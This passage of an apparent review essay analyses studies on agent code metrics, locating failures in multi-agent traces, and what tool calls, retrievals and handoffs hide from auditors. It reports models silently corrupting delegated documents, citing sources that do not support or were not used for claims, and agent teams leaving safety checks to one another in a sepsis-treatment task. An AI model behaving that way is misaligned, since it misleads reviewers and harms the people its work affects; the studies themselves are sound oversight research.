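| Tool definitions | tool calls | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Model names | different models used | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| Calls that shorten or filter the context | context transformations | −0.01 | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.14 |

None of the 52 metrics counts retrievals or handoffs.

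Only the number of places in the code that call a model predicted maintenance trouble well. Like other counts taken from a design, it can differ greatly from the number of model calls in a run. The number of tool definitions is an even poorer guide to the number of tool calls, because an agent whose only tool is a command line can use it many times in a run. So the 0.01 for tool definitions isn't evidence that long chains of tool calls are easy to deal with.

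The correlation between McCabe's count and maintenance outcomes fell from 0.39 to 0.06 when Xu and colleagues controlled for length, with which the count correlates at 0.87. The correlation for the number of places that call a model stayed at 0.38, because that number hardly rises with length. The researchers don't report length's own correlation with the outcomes, but the formula for partial correlation and the figures for McCabe's count imply that it is roughly 0.42. The number of memory attributes correlates with the outcomes at 0.50 before any adjustment, so a team that could use only one number would do slightly better with it than with length. After controlling for length, the correlation for memory attributes is 0.40, which means they account for about 16% of the variation that length leaves unexplained.

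### Distinct elements or sheer volume?

Xu and colleagues conclude that maintenance trouble is related to how many distinct elements a component manages, and only weakly to how much code or text it contains. A 400-line component with thirty memory attributes gives a developer more to keep track of than one of the same length with three. In their view, eight of the ten surviving metrics measure this breadth, and the other two, both Halstead metrics, weakly reflect size.

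They give three reasons for the 42 failures. Some metrics mostly measure length. For example, a version of Halstead's volume for prompts correlates at 0.97 with word count. Others, such as the share of vague words like "appropriate", barely vary and so can't correlate with anything. They think the rest measure how developers write specifications rather than how complicated the component is. Components whose prompts covered more aspects of the task, such as format and role, tended to have slightly less trouble.

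The distinct-elements explanation fits the measures that passed better than those that failed, so anyone who had used it to choose measures in advance would have picked many that failed as well. Tool definitions, model names, imported classes (0.03), different command verbs in the prompts (−0.05) and different ways of parsing a model's output (−0.10) are all counts of distinct elements, but none of them passed. The share of conditional instructions did pass, although it is a proportion rather than a count.

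The third reason for failure is also too broad. Xu and colleagues put most of the 42 metrics under it and describe them as having partial correlations of zero or less, but only 18 of the 42 have a negative average. They use the share of instructions that state a constraint as an example of both the second reason and the third. They also count the variety of words in the prompts as a failure, but its partial correlations are −0.24, −0.19 and −0.23, meaning that components with more varied wording had less trouble. It should count as an eleventh survivor because their stated rule is two-sided.

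Small changes in how a count is defined can matter more than the underlying idea. The number of attributes that a component's set-up code creates has an average of −0.20, while the number that its other methods use has an average of 0.33. The count of memory attributes includes an attribute only if its name contains one of nine words, such as "history", "state" or "log", so a developer who renamed "history" to "messages" would lower the count without changing how the program works. Memory attributes are also largely a subset of all attributes, so the first and third rows of the table of survivors are partly the same finding.

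### What a commit history measures

Months of activity and number of authors are doubtful measures of maintenance trouble because they also depend on a project's age and popularity. A component in a six-month-old project can have at most six active months, and a famous project attracts more contributors than an obscure one, however simple its code. If older and more popular projects also have agents with more features, then the number of memory attributes and model calls will rise with both measures, even if these features don't make the code harder to maintain.

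A project's age can make a large difference in studies of technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts create later. Developers often admit to such debt in comments like "TODO: fix this properly". In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) repeated a 2021 analysis on a sample of the same machine-learning projects. The median time before a file received its first such comment had risen from 10 days to 441. They attribute the increase to the projects' maturity and advise researchers to treat a repository's maturity as a confounder. Xu and colleagues controlled for length but not for age or popularity.

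Most changes aren't repairs. In *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) classified more than 42,000 commits to eight frameworks for building agents and found that 40.8% were improvements, 27.4% were corrections and 24.3% were adaptations to outside changes. A component with many active months may therefore be one that people keep improving.

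Timing is also a problem, because Xu and colleagues compared counts from the current code with the commits that produced it. Every new feature can add an attribute or a model call, so frequent changes may have caused the high counts. Instructions for agents often grow this way. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 project instruction files, which developers extended through frequent small additions. To predict trouble in the ordinary sense, a count would have to come before it, as the past changes did in Graves and colleagues' study of later faults.

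Repeated fixes are the best of the three outcomes, although half the components had none. The older metrics correlate with repeated fixes much more strongly than their averages suggest. Halstead's measures of effort and difficulty have partial correlations of 0.35 and 0.32, close to the 0.37 for model calls, and McCabe's count just clears the threshold at 0.19. All three metrics failed because of the other two outcomes, months and authors. Those two outcomes also account for the entire negative result for calls that shorten the context, since the correlation between these calls and repeated fixes is −0.01. Perhaps developers added context management mainly to newer components, which have had less time to accumulate months and authors.

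### 118 components, but fewer independent ones

Components in the same repository share a team, an age and a coding style, so 118 of them provide less information than 118 components from unrelated projects. Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of components per repository and ρ is the correlation between components in the same repository. Dividing the number of components by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent components.

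The 18 repositories contributed 118 components, an average of about 6.6 each. Xu and colleagues don't report ρ, but if it were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 5.6 × 0.2 = 2.1, and the 118 components would carry as much information as about 56 independent ones. The threshold for significance would rise from 0.18 to about 0.27.

Only the counts of memory attributes and of places that call a model exceed 0.27 on all three outcomes. RFC falls just below 0.27 on active months. The counts of prompt templates and compound conditions fall below it on all three outcomes, and the share of conditional instructions falls below it on two.

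The value of 0.2 for ρ is an assumption. For a correlation between a metric and an outcome, ρ is roughly the within-repository similarity on the metric multiplied by the similarity on the outcome, so 0.2 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.45 on each. That seems plausible for months and authors, which depend heavily on the project, but less certain for repeated fixes. If ρ were 0.1, five of the ten metrics would pass. But the repositories contributed between 1 and 17 components each, and uneven groups lose more information than equal ones. Allowing for this at ρ = 0.2 reduces the 118 to an effective sample size of about 44 and raises the threshold to 0.30, and the same two metrics still pass.

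This correction widens the margin of error but doesn't remove the influence of a project's age. Removing that influence would require comparing components with others from the same repository, or at least of the same age.

Xu and colleagues also ran 156 significance tests, checking 52 metrics against three outcomes. To guard against lucky results, they required a metric to pass on all three. This guard is weakened because the outcomes overlap, since a component that many people changed will usually have changed in many months too. Counting both directions, the number of useless metrics expected to pass by chance lies between nearly zero (if the outcomes were completely unrelated) and 2.6 (if they were identical). This is another reason to doubt the weaker metrics that passed.

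The prompt metrics are the most fragile, although Xu and colleagues found that all three purely prompt-based metrics stayed significant when they controlled for the number of attributes as well as length. They call the number of attributes the strongest code metric, but memory attributes were stronger. They also repeated the main analysis with six different minimum lengths. Memory attributes stayed between 0.35 and 0.45, while the share of conditional instructions ranged from 0.06 to 0.31 and was weaker when they included shorter components. A value of 0.06 is far from significant at any of the sample sizes they used.

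### Twenty unseen components

Xu and colleagues also tested the metrics on 20 components from six repositories left out of the main study. These components were much longer, with a median of 939 lines. After controlling for length, maintenance trouble had a correlation of 0.44 with the number of attributes, 0.40 with memory attributes, and 0.19 with each of the two measures of conditional instructions. The correlation for RFC fell to 0.08, and those for the McCabe and Halstead metrics turned negative.

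With 20 components, a partial correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, and none of these do. The 95% confidence interval for memory attributes runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.72, even treating all 20 components as independent. That range includes both no relationship and a strong one, so the result for memory attributes is encouraging but inconclusive. RFC's partial correlation of 0.08 is too uncertain to show that RFC fails to predict maintenance trouble on new projects.

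The number of places that call a model ranked second in the main study, but Xu and colleagues don't include it among the metrics they report as holding up. They say the "two strongest" metrics kept their effect, meaning attributes and memory attributes. Their explanation is that newer frameworks wrap model calls in their own functions, which a tool that searches for familiar call patterns will miss. If so, the count may still be useful in principle, but someone has to keep updating the tool. Traces that record each model call as its own step would avoid this problem.

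### Bugs, debt and revisions

No other group appears to have repeated the study. Research on bugs and technical debt in AI software offers some indirect checks, particularly on how much prompts matter.

Prompts appear to cause few of the bugs reported in agents. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 agent bugs in *When Agents Fail*. Faulty prompts accounted for 6.3% of those from Stack Overflow, a programming help site, and 5.6% of those from GitHub. In *SelfHeal*, Islam, Raza and Wardat (2026) studied the repairs for 930 bugs and found that only 5–7% changed a prompt. The two studies aren't independent, because they share a first author and draw on the same sites.

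Developers' own comments give a similar figure. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) read a sample of 998 comments admitting to technical debt in Python files that use language models. Of these, 6.61% were about prompts, the most common topic specific to language models, followed by settings such as output randomness at 4.51%.

But all these sources probably undercount problems with prompts. A bad prompt often produces a wrong answer without an error message, which people are less likely to notice or report. In the Stack Overflow posts behind *SelfHeal*, crashes were more than ten times as common as wrong outputs, though wrong outputs were harder to debug. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) argues that most prompt debt is silent and turns up in production rather than in comments. The small share of bugs traced to prompts is therefore compatible with Xu and colleagues'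 finding, but doesn't support it.

The location of bugs fits the weak result for tool definitions somewhat better. In *When Agents Fail*, 57.1% of the Stack Overflow bugs were in the agent's core, and tools came second. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) found 25% of bugs in the parts that deal with models, 20% in those that coordinate the work and 15% in those that carry out actions. Neither comparison adjusts for how much code each part contains, so differences in size could explain both results.

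Selvanayagam and colleagues included length when they looked for predictors of lasting debt. They trained a classifier to distinguish the quarter of debt comments that survived longest from the quarter that developers removed fastest. In projects built on language models, the three most useful predictors were all measures of size: the number of lines changed in the commit, the number of code tokens in the file and the number of lines in the file. The classifier was right 82% of the time, but it had no counts of model calls, memory attributes or prompts, so we can't tell from this study whether such counts would have improved its predictions. The software that found the comments was also unreliable, since 44% of a hand-checked sample were not about debt.

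Research on agent skills has the same problem. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts and documents, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced 84,200 skills through their commit histories. Only 4% had changed more than 20 times, and 86.9% of those were packages with extra files. Huang and colleagues conclude that complex skills closely tied to a project need more maintenance. But at least half of all the skills they examined include scripts or data files, and they didn't control for size. About half of the changes to the most active skills were improvements.

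In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) looked for nine bad practices in how programs use language models and found at least one in 73.5% of 692 projects. This shows how common the practices are but not whether they lead to more repairs.

### Easy to maintain or easy to audit

Xu and colleagues say that their tool's 52 metrics don't cover what happens while an agent runs, including retrieval and interactions between agents. Those interactions may cause much of the maintenance trouble. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an insurance workflow in which agents for car, home and life policies worked one after another. Each handoff added another possible point of failure, and a change to one step could mean revalidating the whole chain. This is one observer's account, without measurements.

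None of these studies measured whether a reviewer could work out what an agent had done. An agent that needs little maintenance doesn't necessarily keep good audit records. Storing an approval number would make the refund assistant easier to audit, but it would also take more code, more commits and probably more fixes.

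## Are failures harder to locate in longer runs?

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. It is closer to auditing than maintenance is, because it starts from a trace and produces an answer that someone can mark right or wrong. Researchers have mostly tested language models on this task, so the results are more relevant to automated review than to how long people take. But people had to read the traces to produce the answer keys, and their difficulty doing so is also evidence of how hard failures are to locate.

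### The decisive error

Most later studies use a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Take a failed run and imagine correcting one mistaken step, leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the later ones adjust. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was a decisive error. A run can contain several, and the earliest counts as the cause:

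t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run with step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one.

In the refund run, t* is 5. If the summary at step 5 had kept the approval clause, the second model would presumably have sent the case to a manager. Refusing the refund at step 6 would also have followed the shop's rules, but step 5 came earlier.

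Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions, often by browsing the web. For 126 of the runs, a program assembled a team of agents to suit the question. These runs have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and have 5 to 130 steps.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, or about 27 minutes per run. They sometimes had to visit the websites the agent had used to check whether it had missed the information or the site never had it. At first they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. They also left out most of Magentic-One's runs on one set of questions because the long logs were too complex to annotate, which is informal evidence that longer runs are harder for people to label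 too.

The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the labelled step. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and picks a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it flags as a mistake. In binary search, it picks the half of the log that seems to contain the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. GPT-4o found the exact step in 12.5% to 25.5% of the short logs and 3.5% to 8.8% of the long ones, depending on the method and on whether it was given the right answer to the original question.

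### The decline with length

Zhang and colleagues divided the 58 long logs into five bands: 5–17 steps, 19–29, 31–49, 51–91 and 93–130. All three methods got worse at finding the failure step as the logs grew longer, and they found almost none in the longest band. Their accuracy at naming the responsible agent also fell, but less steeply.

This result covers models from 2024 and early 2025, and it rests on very few successes. An accuracy of 3.5% to 8.8% on 58 logs means two to five correct answers, spread over five length bands of about a dozen logs each. A method with 7% accuracy at every length would still have a 42% chance of getting none right in a band of twelve.

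Two of the methods would also get worse with length even if the model judged each step equally well. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of correct steps. The step-by-step method would then reach an error at step 5 without a false alarm in 66% of runs, but an error at step 50 in fewer than 1%. Binary search takes three choices in a log of 8 steps and seven in a log of 128. If each choice is right 80% of the time, the method succeeds in 51% of the shorter logs and 21% of the longer ones. A human reviewer can reconsider a false alarm, so these declines may be due more to the procedures than to any inherent difficulty of long logs.

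### Better prompts, methods and models

A simpler problem with the all-at-once method was that its prompt didn't number the steps. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added step numbers and a short reminder of the experts' labelling guidance, which raised GPT-4o's score on the long logs from 6% to 24%. Without step numbers, a model has to count the steps itself and will probably miscount more often in a longer log, so counting errors may explain some of the original decline.

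*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published score on the long logs with GPT-4o. Its method starts at the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer, and works backward through the steps that supplied its information. It then goes forward, noting where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. These two searches produce at most four candidates, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

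The method found the exact step in 32.8% of the long logs and 50.0% of the short ones. Without the part that follows how errors spread, it found the exact step in only 1.7% of the long logs.

Liao and colleagues also split the long logs into six bands by length and report that accuracy held up relatively well in the longer ones. But each band contains only 9 to 11 runs. A method that is right a third of the time could easily get from one to five runs right out of nine, so this result can't rule out a substantial decline.

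With plain prompting, newer models score almost the same on average as Liao's method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the faulty step in 43% to 52% of short logs (48.6% on average) and 25% to 39% of long ones (32.9% on average). Judging by the percentages, the study used only 28 long logs, so each one changes a model's score by 3.6 points.

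The study mainly examines information that smaller models hold internally but leave out of their answers. It uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out the failing step. On long logs, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen found 28.6% of the failing steps, while the model itself found at most 7.1% with any of three prompting methods. So part of the difficulty may lie in stating the answer rather than finding it.

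That fits the effect of numbering the steps, but another possible explanation is that the probes may have learned which agents or positions are usually to blame, because the researchers trained them on labelled runs from the same dataset. The probes also did better on short logs, averaging about 43% across seven models, compared with about 24% on long ones. The study has no finer breakdown by length.

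### Allowing for chance

A short log offers fewer wrong answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, a random guess finds the right step in 19.1% of the short logs and 4.2% of the long ones. (GPT-4o's all-at-once scores on the short logs, 12.5% and 13.5%, were therefore worse than guessing.) Any comparison between short and long logs has to allow for this, and there are two common ways to do it. One divides the score by the chance level. The other takes the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

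(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Applied to Liao's method, they give opposite answers:

| | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Exact-step accuracy | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Accuracy as a multiple of chance | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| Share of the possible gain over chance | 38% | 30% |

The method does three times as well on long logs as on short ones when scored as a multiple of chance, but somewhat worse when scored by the share of possible gain. The multiple is a poor basis for comparison because its maximum depends on log length. A perfect score on the short logs would be only 5.2 times chance, which is still below the 7.8 reached on the long logs.

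The share of possible gain has a fixed maximum of 100%, but it is based on the assumption that a model either can identify the faulty step or guesses at random among all the steps. A model might instead narrow every log down to three candidate steps and pick one at random. It would be right a third of the time at any log length, but its share of the possible gain would be 18% on the short logs and 30% on the long ones.

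Even with the second correction, the evidence for a difference is weak, because with 58 long logs, sampling error alone could account for the gap between 38% and 30%. The chance level used for the short logs may also be too high. Zheng and colleagues report that the short logs average nine steps, and a random guess among nine is right 11% of the time. Using 11% would raise the short logs' share of the possible gain from 38% to 44%.

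The short and long logs also come from different agent systems, so correcting for chance cannot isolate the effect of length. A comparison within one system is better, and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Its method, which like Liao's maps how later steps depend on earlier ones, found the exact step in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. All of these runs must come from Magentic-One, since the other logs have at most 10 steps.

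The method found the correct step in 11 of the 24 medium-length runs and 5 of the 29 longest. Random guessing would find roughly 5% and 1.5% of the steps, so the shares of possible gain are about 43% and 16%. The multiples of chance are again higher for the longest runs, at about 12 against 9. If length made no difference, a gap this large would be unusual, though with so few runs the true gap could be much smaller. This is the best evidence from Who&When that a current method still has more trouble with longer runs.

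### Longer runs from other tasks

Who&When has few very long runs, but several 2026 collections have many more. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on finding the first mistake in each of 885 failed runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assembled 1,140 failures from five sources, with a median of 48 steps after the decisive error. SearchAuditor, which Liang and colleagues developed for their failed web searches, uses three prompts to examine each run from different angles and a fourth to settle disagreements.

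| Task | Source | Average length of a failed run | Best exact-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological data analysis | Rahman and colleagues | 11.7 steps | 63.2% |
| Software repair | Rahman and colleagues | 27.8 steps | 26.8% |
| Work in a computer terminal | Rahman and colleagues | 34.8 steps | 32.3% |
| Web search | Liang and colleagues | 73.1 messages | 44.9% |
| Five mixed sources | *LongRCA Bench* | 156.3 steps | 24.1% |

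The shortest runs have the highest score and the longest have the lowest, but in between, longer runs don't always score lower. Claude Opus 4.6 found the first mistake in 24.6% of terminal runs and only 7.2% of software repairs, although the terminal runs were longer on average. Web searches have a higher score than either. Their message count includes search results, which can't be the answer, so only about half the messages are possible answers.

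Rahman and colleagues conclude that length itself makes failures harder to locate. They describe exact-step accuracy as independent of length without accounting for the chance level. They also say the decline holds within each task, but the preprint has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be.

Their data suggest that the position of the mistake may matter as well. The median first mistake was at step 2.5 in the biology runs, 7 in the terminal runs and 14 in the software repairs, and the best scores decline in that order. Half of the failed biology runs went wrong in the first two steps, so always guessing the step where more of those mistakes occurred would be right at least a quarter of the time, without reading the run. A uniform random guess is therefore too low a baseline when mistakes tend to occur in the same place.

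In Liang's web searches, by contrast, 46% of the critical errors came in the last third of the run. Their position varied with the kind of error: the median was 40% of the way through when the agent had never looked for the key evidence, and 84% when it had accepted an answer that broke one of the question's conditions. A reviewer can therefore have to read much more of one run than of another of the same length before reaching the error.

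*LongRCA Bench* tested six methods, all using the same underlying model, on Who&When and on its own longer runs. Five scored 30% to 36% on Who&When but 3% to 13% on the longer runs. The paper cautions that the two collections also differ in their tasks and workflows, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of length. The paper's own method, which checks whether a faulty step was only following a faulty instruction, scored the 24.1% shown in the table. Its accuracy ranged from 18.8% on travel planning to 38.3% on software repair.

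### Uncertain labels

All these scores assume that the label is right. For *LongRCA Bench*, 22 graduate students labelled the runs, and some runs went to more than one student. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements, but a method that matches the final label 24.1% of the time looks less poor when compared with the students' 40.3% agreement.

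Annotators agreed much more on Rahman's shorter runs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.73 for the location of the first mistake. Length may not explain the difference, because the first mistake is easier to identify than the decisive error, and Rahman's annotators could see suggestions from a language model, which may have drawn them toward the same answers.

Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the long Who&When logs and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they considered certain and 7% of the uncertain ones. GPT-4o matched 44% and 24%, respectively. In seven of the uncertain cases, Ma and colleagues saw no clear error at the labelled step. In five, one agent had given a bad instruction and another had carried it out badly, so the failure could be attributed to either.

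The most common problem, in nine of the 14 cases, was that the agents made several attempts at the task. One run has four attempts, each with a new plan and its own mistakes, and correcting any of several steps might have made the run succeed. Longer runs have more room for repeated attempts, so a long run may get a low score because several steps could reasonably be blamed, rather than because the right one is hard to find. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly keeps the annotators' differing views as information instead of forcing a consensus.

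Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, because the trouble built up gradually. Other collections leave out such ambiguous runs. Liang and colleagues discarded cases with several errors of similar weight, and *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses only the 86 runs on which at least two of three annotators agreed. If long runs are ambiguous more often, leaving out the ambiguous ones makes failures in long runs look easier to locate than they are.

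Planting errors deliberately avoids much of this uncertainty. Who&When Pro, a later collection of runs with planted errors, averages 7.5 steps per run. Deng and colleagues found that the model GLM-5.2, given each whole log at once, located 69.7% of the errors in a sample of 300 runs. On the original Who&When, it located 17.9%. Length can't explain most of that gap, because even if the model had failed on every long log in Who&When, it would have located only 26% of the errors in the short ones.

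On the original logs, 28.8% of its answers were off by exactly one step, more than were exactly right. Adjacent steps are often an instruction and its execution, so some of these misses may be disagreements about which of the two to blame. An answer one step off is almost as useful as the right one to someone who will read that part of the trace anyway.

Researchers can check a diagnosis without labels by rerunning the agent. Ma and colleagues change the suspected step, keep everything before it and let the agents continue. With Magentic-One, this turned 18% to 28% of failures into successes, depending on the questions. Liang and colleagues did the same with 213 failed searches by the model Kimi-K2.6. Resuming at the step SearchAuditor had identified, with its advice on what to do differently, fixed 17.4% of them. Starting from scratch fixed 9.4%. Resuming at the same step with only a general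 reminder to think carefully fixed 5.6%, so identifying the step was of little use without advice specific to the error.

### The same runs with less to read

Hard tasks tend to produce long runs, because struggling agents change their plans and try again. The model that reviews the log may have trouble with the task for the same reasons. A low score on long runs could then come from the difficulty of the task rather than the length of the run, and comparing one set of runs with another can't show which.

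Varying how much of the same run the reviewing model reads at once avoids this problem, because the task, the error and the label stay the same. Deng's method divides a long log into segments and examines each in full alongside summaries of the others. Without this division, exact-step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 44.6%. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead filters the log before a model reads it, which raised exact-step accuracy on Who&When by an average of 7.7 percentage points across six attribution methods.

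Both results suggest that the amount of text itself makes failures harder for a model to locate. But the filter keeps the parts of the log that seem relevant to the failure, which also gives the model a hint about where to look.

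## Do tool calls, retrievals, handoffs and summaries hide different amounts?

Some types of step hide more than others, but the type matters less than whether the step rewrites text and whether the trace keeps the text from before and after. Shortening a log can help a reviewer who still has the original, but agents also work from shortened text during a run, and often nobody keeps the original. In a plain count of steps, a summary that dropped a page of policy counts the same as a database lookup that anyone can check in seconds.

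### Tool calls

A tool call is usually the easiest step to check, because ordinary software carries it out and the request and result are definite. If the trace stores both, a reviewer can see that the refund assistant looked up one order and that the result showed the kettle had arrived 41 days earlier. Repeating the call is a weaker check, because the order database may now list the kettle as refunded. It can also be unsafe, since repeating step 7 could pay out another $60.

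Reviewers can repeat a run more safely with stored tool results than with live ones. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) describes TRACE, a program that records the full context before each model call and can give an agent fixed tool results. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from the same search results, while Hagar varied the stored notes about the user. A note expressing a preference for one publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A reviewer could test a suspicious run the same way, by changing one input and keeping the rest fixed. This requires many repetitions because model output varies, and the provider must still offer the same model.

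To audit tool calls that edit files, a reviewer needs the successive versions of each file as well as the stored requests. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports a test of 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. Even the leading models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. The errors were few but severe, and the models gave no warning of them. A trace that records only "file saved" after each edit looks the same whether or not the content was corrupted.

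### Retrievals

The owner of a retrieved document may later edit or delete it, which *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions as a limit on repeating its own study. Dead links are a minor problem soon after a run, since only one of 2,159 link checks failed for GPT-5.4. The larger problem is that the cited page often doesn't support the claim. Across 130 research questions, at least 94% of the links from each leading commercial model worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

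Other studies report quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and a 2026 benchmark on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source research systems and found adequate citations for 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed them. Differences in scoring rules explain some of the spread. Hirsch and colleagues count a missing citation as a failure, while Onweller and colleagues apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may be more than the citation was meant to support.

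Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls. Theirs is one of the few experiments to change a structural count while keeping the model the same.

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported, GPT-5.4 | Claims supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The figures for two calls may rest on very few claims (11 out of 14 is 78.6%), but support kept falling at the deeper settings. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout, so a reviewer who only clicked on links would miss the drop in support. More calls predicted less reliable citations here, though by very different amounts for the two models.

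A citation can also support a claim that the model didn't get from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. To test this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. For example, if the passages said that a bridge opened in 1932 and the researchers changed this to 1955, the new answer would show whether the model used the passages (1955) or relied on memory (1932).

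Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying them. The rates also depend on how implausible the false date is. For one model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by a few years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. The models had at most 15 billion parameters, so the rates for today's leading models, which are larger, could be quite different.

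Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents trained this way with the models they started from, on four datasets. Only one of the twelve differences was statistically significant, and in that case the trained agent's citations were less faithful.

### Handoffs

Handing work to another model can preserve nearly all of the information. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed briefs containing twelve facts through six successive models, each of which saw only the previous message and had to restate it in full. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six steps in every message format, compared with 61% to 82% for a small 1.5-billion-parameter model.

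Zeng also replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third step in the small model's chains. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of cases. No model could have corrected it, since nothing else in the message revealed the right name. Four entries that agree on a name may therefore give a reviewer only one piece of evidence.

Zeng's models only had to copy facts. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied knowledge that agents had to work out for themselves, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played a game eight times, or eight agents played once each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. After eight rounds, the chains had learned about as much as a single agent had after roughly two and a half to four. Liu then varied what each agent received. These are the average scores,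 out of 5, for one model (GPT-6.1 Sol) on the ten games where its chains lost the most:

| What the player of each round has from earlier rounds | Score |
|---|---|
| Its own memory (the same agent plays every round) | 4.24 |
| The complete record of earlier rounds | 4.29 |
| A note written from the complete record | 3.47 |
| A note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |

Changing the agent didn't lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered it by about 0.8 points, and compressing repeatedly lowered it by another 1.8. The losses were smaller over all 56 games, where this model averaged 4.41 with its own memory and 3.77 in the chain. Still, the last three rows of the table involve the same seven handoffs, so counting handoffs doesn't show whether a chain lost almost nothing or most of what it had learned.

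*Handoff Debt* (2026) found that a second coding agent given the first agent's full trace didn't have to rediscover what the first had tried, but that full traces become impractical in longer work.

### Who checks the whole

A team can also lose track of whose job it is to check the finished product. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the data provided made it impossible to do both. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager divided it among eight programmers running on the same model.

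With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 1 to 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The effect of using a team therefore varied widely, even though the team structure and its eight assignments stayed the same.

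The researchers used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often, even though nine agents had more chances than one. In a statistical model that pooled the sepsis runs, the single agent's 24-point advantage shrank to 4 points after accounting for the three behaviors. This is good evidence that agents in teams leave problems to one another, but it isn't conclusive, because the model reading the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, and on the news task the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

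Adding reviewers added steps but did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements. An investigator reading an ordinary team's trace may find eight completed assignments, each acceptable by itself, and nothing showing that a test was missed. Nian and colleagues describe a related gap, in which the log shows which agent called a service but not which agent delegated the task to the caller.

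### Summaries

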